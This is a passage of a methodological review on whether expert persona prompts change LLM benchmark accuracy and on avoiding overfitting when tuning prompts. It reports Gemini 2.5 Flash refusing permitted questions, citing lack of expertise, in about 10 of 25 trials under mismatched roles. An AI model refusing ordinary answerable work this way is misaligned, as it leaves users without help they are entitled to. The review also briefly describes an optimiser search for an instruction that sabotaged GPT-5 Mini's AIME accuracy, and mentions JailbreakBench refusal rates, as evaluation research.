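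That interval extends almost six points in each direction. If the others are similar, a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone undetected. Asking each question 25 times removes most of the random variation in individual answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

The baseline was also not neutral, because its system prompt, the GPQA default, already claimed ability: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The study therefore compares a general claim of ability with a specific one. In its summary, the lab does not state whether the roles replaced the default prompt or were added to it, or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

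Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, measured the effect more precisely in one newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The expert prompts came from a public collection of 503 profiles, each a manual of around 2,500 words on how a member of one profession frames problems, chooses tools and checks results. Kassis tested the model on 4,488 questions from nine science tasks, changing only the system prompt and scoring the answers by fixed rules. The table gives the average difference from the baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant."

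| System prompt | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-sentence role, the opening line of the matching profile | −0.1 points |
| Full profile of the matching profession | −0.6 points |
| Full profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 points |
| General guide to scientific rigour, with no field named | +0.3 points |

Kassis reports the full-profile figure, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2, and the other figures come from subtraction. The full profile is therefore unlikely to produce an average gain of even half a point on these tasks. Kassis works for K-Dense, which made the profiles, and so had no obvious incentive to find that they don't help.

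Counting failed requests as wrong answers would have wrongly suggested that the expert profile improved accuracy. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, provider errors caused 27.9% of requests with the short baseline prompt to fail the first time, against 1.2% with the full profile. If those failures count as wrong answers, the baseline scores 54.0% and the full profile 71.6%, an apparent gain of 17.6 points. Expertise doesn't explain this gain, because the unrelated profile scored 71.9% and the general guide 72.2%. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the baseline scored 71.4% and the full profile 72.2%. It is unclear why long prompts failed less often.

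Long roles can also make an agent run out of tokens or time. Kassis gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems, with tools and a limit on tokens and time, and ran each three times. It solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with a bioinformatician's profile. The software sent the profile again at every turn, and the agent hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 at baseline. In the first run, the success rates among attempts that finished were almost identical (87.8% and 87.9%).

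### Whether the role has to fit the question

A role that matches the question's subject does little or no better than one that doesn't. On GPQA Diamond, Basil and colleagues compared expert roles from the question's own field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated field, such as an economist for a physics question. None significantly improved accuracy over the baseline. In Kassis's test, the unrelated profile did about as well as the matching one.

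Luz de Araujo and colleagues measure this with a metric they call fidelity. They rank a set of roles by how well each ought to do, rank them again by how well they did, and take Kendall's rank correlation between the two:

τ(expected order, observed order).

Researchers ordered roles by how close they were to the task's subject and found no significant correlation between closeness and accuracy on most tasks. Across all models and tasks, each step closer to the subject added an average of 0.2 percentage points to accuracy.

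More specialised roles did better, adding 0.8 points with each step from a broad expert ("math") to a focused one and then to a niche one. But another model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote these roles after seeing the question, so they may have contained hints. One of the worked examples it received turns a question about the size of a pizza into a role for an expert in computing the area of a circle, which reveals the method. In another, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts what it knows, and the niche expert is good at applying information from text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which restates the task's main instruction. Testing a prompt that named the topic or gave the instruction, without claiming any expertise, would show how much of the gain came from the hint.

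A mismatched expert role can lower accuracy much more than a well-matched one raises it. When given an expert role from outside the question's field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. With that many refusals, its average accuracy could not exceed 58%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that roles also sometimes narrowed a model's answers and kept it from using knowledge it had.

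These refusals are some of the better evidence for the second premise. A real economist might well decline a question about quantum mechanics, so the model became less useful by playing its role faithfully. Newer models may refuse less often. In Kassis's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only about 0.3 points below its baseline with an unrelated profile, which is too small a drop for refusals on that scale. Evaluators should still avoid using one specialised role across a mixed benchmark, since "You are a chemist" is the wrong role for 13 of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro.

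### Ignorant roles and irrelevant details

Roles that imply ignorance lower scores, though not on every model. Basil and colleagues told models that they were a layperson, a young child who mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse with all three roles, and GPT-4o did worse as the four-year-old. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, gained 9.8 points as the young child, with an interval from 2.9 to 16.4. The argument for roles gives no reason to expect this gain, and the researchers attributed it to another quirk.

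Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested roles with six levels of education. From worst to best average effect, these were: uneducated, primary school, middle school, graduate, high school and college. Of the 15 pairs, 13 are in the expected order and two are not, so the rank correlation is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Each extra level added about 0.7 points. Results followed the expected order most closely for the largest Llama and Gemma models, and mostly did not follow it for the Qwen models.

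So the second premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion still fails. One explanation is that a prompt can easily make a model leave out what it learned in training, but can't add to that knowledge. If the default answer is already close to the model's best, a role can make it much worse but only slightly better. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

Irrelevant details are more troubling, because they should do nothing at all. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave their models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. Their robustness metric is the worst result in the group:

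the minimum, over all irrelevant roles, of S(m, irrelevant role) − S(m, no role).

The effect on accuracy was significantly negative on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and some drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The metric exaggerates small effects because it takes the minimum. Suppose that names make no difference and that each measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the twelve differences are independent, the worst will still be about 2.4 points below zero on average. Chance could therefore explain some of the small drops, but not one of 30 points. Expert roles also produced drops this large, of 33.6 and 34.1 points in two cases, so such drops are not unique to irrelevant details. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, so a role that changed the layout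 of the reply could lower the score without any change in knowledge, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether that happened.

The researchers also told the models that attributes irrelevant to the task should not affect their reasoning or output. This made the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, more robust without losing the benefit of expert roles. It tended to worsen results on the smaller models.

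### Large losses on small models

The strongest evidence that expert roles reduce accuracy comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, University of Southern California, 2026). It tested expert roles on MMLU, an older and easier benchmark than MMLU-Pro, with about 14,000 four-option questions. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a role of about five tokens and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. The paper's text does not name the model behind these figures, but they are closest to the results for Qwen2.5-7B in its table.

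That table also gives results for five small models, with each group of subjects under the role that the researchers assigned to it:

| Model | All subjects | Science and technology | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 68.3% → 68.3% | 82.7% → 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 58.9% → 45.1% | 77.3% → 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 50.9% → 48.4% | 69.5% → 66.3% |
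| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 46.9% → 44.5% | 60.6% → 57.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 55.7% → 36.0% | 61.2% → 40.5% |

The last two are small models that learned to reason from the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

The losses are real, but expertise does not explain all of them well. The researchers had no expert role for the social sciences or for MMLU's "other" subjects, and used a description of a helpful assistant instead. All of Qwen2.5-7B's loss in the table came from those two groups. Its scores did not change in science and technology or in the humanities, where it had an expert role. Llama-3.1-8B, however, lost 13.8 points in science and technology with an expert role. It did almost as badly with roles in general, averaging 49.1% across all twelve in the study.

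The researchers showed the model five worked examples and then the question, and took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the next token. This common scoring method avoids unreadable answers, but the model writes nothing and so cannot reason before it chooses. Llama's 21.8% in the social sciences is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that favoured the same letter on every question would score about this, but one that had only lost access to its knowledge should not fall below chance.

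Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that makes it worse at recalling facts from its original training. This would explain why longer roles reduce accuracy more. But they did not look inside the models to test it, and the results could also come from a shift in the probabilities of the answer letters. One test would be to have the same models write out their answers. If the loss in accuracy disappeared, the scoring method would be the more likely cause.

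### System prompt or user message

Hu and colleagues also compared roles in the system prompt with roles in the user's message. Placement mattered most for Llama-3.1-8B, which they regard as the model most thoroughly trained to use system prompts. Its benefits were larger and the damage smaller when the role was in the system prompt. Placement made very little difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. It seems reasonable that training would matter in this way, but the study includes too few models to separate the effect of system-prompt training from other differences between the models.

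Adding a role may also replace a model's default system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B come with default system prompts, which Hu and colleagues kept in their baseline. Replacing the default with an empty system prompt lowered Llama's MMLU score by 4.4 points and Qwen's by 0.4. Part of a role's apparent effect could therefore come from losing the default. Evaluators can check for this by testing the default, an empty system prompt and the role separately.

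### Answers that read as more expert

Roles have clearer effects on open-ended answers, where there is no answer key and another model usually marks the responses. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs or how higher interest rates reduce inflation. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced it.

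The researchers compared a neutral system prompt, a general expert role and two ways of retrieving a role from a library of 38. One method took the role whose text was most similar to the question. The other shortlisted roles the same way and had Gemini Flash choose one.

| Quality | Neutral prompt | General expert role | Role chosen by Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
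| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Overall average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The expert role made the answers deeper but less clear, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Which change mattered more depended on the question. Answers to requests for advice scored slightly higher with the role chosen by Gemini Flash than with the neutral prompt (4.40 against 4.38), but explanations of concepts scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). The method without Gemini Flash had the lowest overall average, 4.35, so choosing the role more carefully helped a little, but it did not remove the loss of clarity.

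The accuracy row shows one model's judgement of another's answers, so it is much weaker evidence than a GPQA score. Answers with retrieved roles were longer and used more specialist terms, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a judge may favour both traits. The questions were also artificial.

Hu and colleagues found this bias in their own work. They had Mistral-7B rate its own answers one at a time, and in mathematics it preferred the version written with a role in 68 of 100 cases. But when a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, marked Mistral's mathematics answers on a separate test, the average score was 9.05 out of 10 without a role and 6.10 with one. Without a role, Mistral correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

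That separate test was MT-Bench, which has ten open-ended questions in each of eight categories. For the model in the paper's main comparison, long expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and technology, and 0.40 for reasoning. Scores for writing and role-play also rose, while scores fell by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. The paper's text doesn't name the model here either, but the figures for reasoning, coding, and science and technology match those for Qwen2.5-7B in its table. Some of these differences may well be noise, because each category has only ten questions.

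A "safety monitor" role had a larger effect, raising the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. That is 14 more refusals out of 79 prompts. The figures were again close to those of Qwen2.5-7B. But the role's full text included directions to look for harm and hold firm against it, so it was closer to an instruction than to a claim of expertise.

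The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, improved on MT-Bench in reasoning, coding, and science and technology with every role tested, whether or not it matched the question. Hu and colleagues think the extra text prompted the models to reason for longer.

### Tests on models released in 2026

Few tests cover recent models. Of these studies, only Kassis's used an answer key with a model from 2026, and it covers a single model. None included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

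*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) tested more of the recent models, but on open-ended work. Its eight models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and four sizes of Qwen3.5. The study used real requests in which a user had assigned a role, and compared versions with and without the role. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". The role was in the user's message, so the study is not direct evidence about system prompts.

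The main judge, the largest Qwen3.5 model, scored the Qwen models' answers 18 to 20 points higher for expert depth, on a percentage scale, when the models were given a role. GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points and Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score did not change. These gains remained after the researchers adjusted for length, and three human raters agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another.

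The effect of an expert role on the judge's ratings of factual correctness ranged from a 4.6-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a 9.1-point rise for the largest Qwen model. But when Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models grade a sample of the answers, whether roles raised or lowered the ratings depended on which model was judging. So the study does not settle whether roles made the tested models more accurate.

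In this test, adding a role made all eight models worse at following rules, as measured by a program rather than a judge. Each request came with rules such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. With a role, the share of answers that obeyed all the rules fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance fell most for rules about the answer's content and less for rules about its outer layout.

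This could affect benchmark scores, because an answer that breaks the format rule may count as wrong. Kassis saw no comparable loss when the role was in the system prompt and the format rule was in the user's message, even though unreadable answers scored zero. The reason could be the placement, or that ending with "Answer: B" is easier than avoiding commas.

The role also led models to add specifics they could not support, a problem that a multiple-choice test would not detect. Ji and colleagues read 321 such failures by the largest Qwen model and found that about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. The increase in unsupported specifics disappeared after they adjusted for length, so it seems to come from the models writing more.

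### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, and they disagree less once these differences are set side by side.

| Study | Place of the role | Baseline | Scoring | Effect of an expert role on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | System prompt | No role | Accuracy on factual questions | No improvement |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Directly before the task | No role | Answer key | Mostly none, some gains and losses |
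| Basil and colleagues | Unclear | "Very intelligent assistant" | Answer key | No reliable gain, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Hu and colleagues | System prompt on MMLU | The model's default prompt, if any | Most probable letter on MMLU | Losses from 1 to 22 points |
| Xiao and colleagues | System prompt | Neutral instruction | Model as judge | Almost none |
| Kassis | System prompt | "Helpful assistant" | Answer key | None |
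| Ji and colleagues | User's message | Same request without the role | Model as judge | Depends on the judge |

Differences in scoring probably explain the disagreement between studies more than any other factor. When models write out an answer and researchers check it against a key, the average effect of an expert role is close to zero. The large average losses all come from Hu and colleagues' test, where small models had to choose a letter immediately. Most of the clear improvements are in expert depth, as judged by other models. A role can make an answer sound more expert without making it more likely to be correct, so studies that score depth and studies that count correct answers may reach opposite conclusions about the same reply.

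The type of task also matters. Someone who asks about chest pain may want a cardiologist's caution and detail, and the role supplies that manner, which is part of a good answer. On a multiple-choice question, manner doesn't count towards the score. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a doctor and a lawyer should give the same answer when asked for the capital of the UK. Anthropic's current advice to use a role for behaviour and tone is consistent with this.

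Differences between models are harder to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from expert roles and its successor did not, perhaps because newer models already answer as experts by default. Meincke says that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first appeared. But in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' tests, larger models benefited more than smaller ones from roles written for each question, which would be surprising if stronger models had less to gain. Those roles may have contained hints, which larger models may be better at using.

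The choice of baseline probably matters less than it seems to. Basil and colleagues compared expert roles with a prompt that praised the model's intelligence, which could have provided some of the same benefit. But Zheng and colleagues compared them with no role, and Kassis with only "You are a helpful assistant", and neither found a gain. For a current model on a test with an answer key, the best prior estimate is therefore that a short, well-matched expert role has about zero effect, though a change of a few points either way is still possible on a particular model or task.

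## How to search for a better prompt without overfitting

Giving a model an expert role adds about nothing to its score on average, but other prompt changes can raise a particular model's score by many points. Evaluators can rarely tell in advance which changes will help, so they have to try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. The best score is then partly luck, because a prompt can happen to suit the questions the evaluator used without suiting the task as a whole. Researchers call this overfitting, although the model's weights stay the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the final score needs separate questions because choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data makes the score too high, not because the model might learn the answers.

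### Dividing the questions

Evaluators should divide the questions into sets before comparing prompts. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends an exploratory set of two to five questions for trying things out by hand, a tuning set with typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and an evaluation set with typically 20% to 30%. No question should be in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The Network says that tuning and reporting results on the same data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

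It also warns that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the rule gives about four exploratory questions, 145 for tuning and 49 for evaluation. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 49 questions is 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%, which is too wide to detect most prompt effects. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so an evaluator could tune on 1,000 of them and keep nearly all the rest for the final score.

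One way around the shortage is to tune the prompt on the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset and keep all 198 Diamond questions for evaluation. But the tuning questions would then be easier than the evaluation questions, so the prompt that works best on them may not be the best one for Diamond.

### Searching by hand

The search starts with a baseline, the plain prompt's score on the tuning set. The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol, published in July 2025, tells researchers to establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. The Network also tells them to check the model itself by confirming that results on the exploratory questions roughly match published scores. If the results fall far short, the cause may be a wrong chat template or a compressed copy of the model, and rewording the prompt won't fix either problem.

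Next, the evaluator reads transcripts of failed attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more work on the setup would solve more tasks. In an extreme example from *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems while still describing the task correctly. They found one that mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey and the Nile. Placing it before each question reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, which an evaluator who saw only the score could mistake for a loss of mathematical ability.

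The evaluator then sorts the failures by cause. Some are fixable, such as refusing, waiting for a confirmation that never comes, trying to use a tool the model doesn't have or ignoring the answer format. Someone who knows no chemistry could spot these failures in a chemistry test, and a general sentence in the system prompt might correct them on every question. Other failures, such as choosing the wrong equation, are real limits. Some instructions also involve trade-offs. For example, telling the model to check every step might prevent slips on short problems but use up the token limit on long ones, so the evaluator has to find out whether it helps overall.

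Counting the causes of failure helps estimate how much a better prompt could raise the score. If the model is right on 75% of the questions it answers properly, removing every fixable failure would bring its score to about 75%, assuming it did equally well on the questions it had failed to answer properly. Further gains would require better answers, which the results on expert roles suggest are harder to get.

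The evaluator then makes one change, aimed at one cause of failure, and reruns the whole tuning set. Rerunning only the failed questions would make almost any change look good, because a model that has an even chance on each question will get about half of such failures right on a second try, even with the same prompt. Small differences are hard to detect even on the whole set. If a new prompt changes the result on 10% of 145 questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/145), or 2.6 percentage points. A gain of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is better, and the counts of each kind of failure remain a better guide.

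Evaluators record each round of the search. The Network asks them to note what they changed, why, how it affected the results and which settings they discarded. Researchers at the AI Security Institute also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Readers also need the record to see how many prompts the evaluator tried, so that they can judge how much the best prompt's score may be due to luck.

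The evaluator should set the stopping rule before starting, to avoid stopping at a lucky high score. The rule might be a fixed number of prompts, or an attempted fix for each of the five most common causes of failure. In a comparison between models, each model needs the same search budget. After the search, the evaluator runs the plain prompt and the chosen prompt once each on the evaluation set. If the evaluator revises the prompt after seeing the results, the evaluation set has become tuning data, and the final score needs new questions.

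### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, so that the model's true accuracy is 60% under each. The evaluator tests each prompt on a different set of 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. The expected best score is

60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

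The evaluator would see a nine-point improvement even though no prompt is better than any other. The multiplier 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 prompts and 2.51 for 100, so the bias grows slowly with the number of prompts. Using four times as many questions halves the bias.

Evaluators normally test every prompt on the same questions, which makes the errors correlated. A hard question tends to be hard under every prompt, so if the set happens to be easy, all 20 scores rise together. This shared luck doesn't help any particular prompt to win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts does, and if any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score becomes

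60 + 1.87 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.75, this is about 65%, so the bias is half as large. The baseline can also distort the comparison. If the plain prompt scored low on these questions by chance, every alternative will seem to improve on it by more than it really does.

Real prompts do differ, and the winner is usually better than average, just not by as much as it seems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, estimate the real share of the winner's lead with a formula from animal breeding:

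s²/(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the part of the measurement error that differs between prompts. Suppose the 20 prompts have true accuracies that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are independent with a standard error of 4.9. The real share is then 9/(9 + 24), or 27%. The winner will seem to be almost 11 points better than the average prompt, but will really be only about 3 points better.

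A fresh evaluation set removes this bias because its questions were not used to choose the prompt. Even if the winning prompt was lucky on the tuning questions, its score on new questions is no more likely to be too high than too low. In the first example, its score on new questions would average 60%.

### How much tuning scores overstate real gains

Hu and Tang measured the bias in a simple automatic search. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a tuning set. In the main experiment, planned in advance, they ran the search with two small models from 2024 (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions by type) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages by purpose). They scored the final instructions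 on 600 questions that the search had never used.

The final tuning score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on new questions with 16 tuning questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K.

The bias matters most when the starting prompt is already good. The researchers repeated the search with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 tuning questions, the apparent gain averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. On new questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. The test was small, with four runs per condition, but it is closer to an evaluator's usual situation than a search that starts from a one-line prompt.

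Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not help. One rule chose the winner on half of the tuning set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this made the final instructions 1.6 points worse on average (standard error 1.2). Checking the result on questions the search had not used was more useful. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 such questions, which added a tenth to the cost of a 16-question search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

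### Automatic search

Programs called prompt optimisers automate the search. They usually divide the tuning data into two parts, using one to generate prompts and the other, the validation set, to choose between them. The evaluation set still stays out of the search.

The simplest of these methods searches at random over worked examples. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. First, the program runs the model on training questions and keeps the attempts that score well as possible examples. Then it draws random sets of these examples, adds each set to the prompt without changing the instruction, and scores the result on the validation questions. Aali and colleagues allowed up to three examples per prompt and used the best prompt from 16 trials.

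MIPROv2 collects worked examples in the same way, but also searches over instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduced the original version, MIPRO. After collecting the examples, the program has a language model write several candidate instructions, based on information such as a summary of the data and sample solutions. In the GEPA experiments, MIPROv2 had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. For a single prompt that makes 324 combinations, too many to test thoroughly, so the program uses Bayesian search. It tries some combinations, fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the choice of instruction and examples, then tries combinations with high predicted scores and updates the model with each result.

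Neither method works out why an answer was wrong. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues developed, has a language model read the failures and revise the prompt, much as a person would. It starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring those that do best on the most validation questions.
2. Run it on a few training questions (three in the original experiments).
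3. Give a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages from a compiler, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Test the revision on the same few questions, and discard it if the score has not improved.
5. Score a successful revision on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Until then, it keeps prompts that solve questions no other prompt solves as candidates for revision, even if their average is lower. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the prompt with the best average.

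GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. Optimising for all six cost $86 with GEPA and $76 with MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues measured these scores on separate test questions, so selection bias doesn't explain the gains. But the starting prompts were very plain. One prompt in the system for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, only named the input and output fields. GEPA replaced it with a page of advice on what to search for next, and the score rose from 38% to 69%. An evaluator who starts from a carefully written prompt should expect much smaller gains.

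*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the revisions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, this time with the relevant passages supplied, GEPA did not improve either model's score. For Qwen, it returned the original one-line prompt, so the elicitation gap was zero. The researchers' handwritten prompt did slightly worse than the one-line prompt on both models.

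Some of the gain on MATH-500 came from better formatting. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer in a box, to prefer exact values to decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular way. As a result, some answers that had narrowly failed to match the expected ones now matched. Such fixes are legitimate, and any search that maximises a score will find them, but it would be wrong to describe the whole increase as hidden mathematical ability.

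The same study shows that a higher score on the tuning questions may mean little. SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed before the task, raised DeepSeek's score on 50 MATH-500 tuning questions by 6 points after 20 attempts. Giummarra and colleagues then simulated 20 attempts with no real improvement, and the best of them typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. On new questions, the edited document raised DeepSeek's score by 0.4 points. In another run, with Qwen on HotpotQA, the score rose 15.6 points on the tuning questions but fell 3.2 points on new ones.

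Hu and Tang also compared GEPA's validation scores with accuracy on 600 new questions, using Qwen3.5-4B and only 16 validation questions:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made the score more accurate, but GEPA did not find better prompts with it, probably because each candidate had to be tested on more questions and the program could try far fewer of them. On TREC, however, MIPROv2's real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

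In capability tests, an automatic optimiser may also supply knowledge instead of eliciting it. Agrawal and colleagues tell the model that writes GEPA's revisions to pick out any specialised facts about the task and add them to the prompt. This makes sense for building a product, but in a test of what a model knows, the prompt may end up containing facts that the tested model lacks, especially if a stronger model wrote it. Fresh evaluation questions don't solve this, because the same facts may help with them too. The evaluator has to read the winning prompt and remove such facts before calling the result an elicited score.

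### Methods that target the system prompt

GEPA can optimise any prompt in a system, but some methods are specifically for system prompts. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025) introduced MetaSPO, which searches for one system prompt that works across many tasks. It alternates between improving the system prompt over several datasets and improving the user prompts. In tests on 14 new datasets, the resulting system prompts worked with a variety of user prompts, and user prompts for new tasks took fewer steps to optimise.

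*SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) optimises a separate system prompt for each task. A "prompt agent", a language model with its own system prompt, reads a mix of successes and failures and proposes a better system prompt for the model being tested. SePO first applies this process to the prompt agent's own system prompt, using several practice tasks, and then to the system prompt for the target task.

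The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the prompt agent. The baseline is a hand-written system prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking.

| Benchmark | Hand-written prompt | SePO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| GPQA | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 91.2% | 96.2% |
| Sudoku | 97.0% | 99.9% |
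| Average | 71.9% | 76.4% |

These are scores on separate test questions, averaged over five runs. The average gain was 2.1 points instead of 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the tested model and Claude Opus 4.6 as the prompt agent. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its 6.7-point gain is at most two problems.

The optimised prompts kept the original role and answer format, and added procedures aimed at particular failures. The MBPP prompt, for example, guards against name clashes with Python's "max" and "min" functions. Since the role stayed the same, the gains came from the added instructions on how to do the task.

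Practising on other tasks cost $37 once, and optimising for each benchmark then cost between $2 and $16. An evaluator with one benchmark would have to pay the whole $37 but could skip the practice stage, since optimising without it still gave an average gain of 3.1 points. Other automatic methods did worse than the hand-written prompt in this comparison. TextGrad, which revises prompts in response to written criticism, averaged 70.4% and cost $15 to $27 per task. MetaSPO's published prompt averaged 71.3%, but Tao and colleagues added only task descriptions and format rules to it and did not optimise the user prompts, so MetaSPO may do better when used as intended.

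### Whether the best prompt stays best

A fresh evaluation set gives an unbiased score for the chosen prompt, but it can't show that the search chose the right one. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the same prompt ranks first when the questions change. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, varying the instructions, reasoning cues and format rules. They ranked the prompts on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. The models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, were small and dated from 2024.

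These are the results with 200 questions:

| Model and benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples (Spearman) | Samples won by the most frequent winner | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.91 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.82 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.86 | 2 of 5 | 4 |

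Phi's prompt rankings on GSM8K were very similar overall across five samples of questions, but three different prompts came first. The same prompts ranked poorly in each sample, while the order of the good ones, which had nearly equal scores, varied. Smaller samples gave less consistent rankings, with correlations ranging from 0.28 to 0.76 for samples of 50 questions. Du and colleagues conclude that rankings are more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their results show this only for Qwen.

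The GSM8K results may also depend more on answer format than on arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B averaged between 23% and 35% with the prompts chosen for it, but Pushkin and colleagues measured the same model at close to 90% with a suitable prompt and scoring method, so most of the failures were probably not errors in reasoning.

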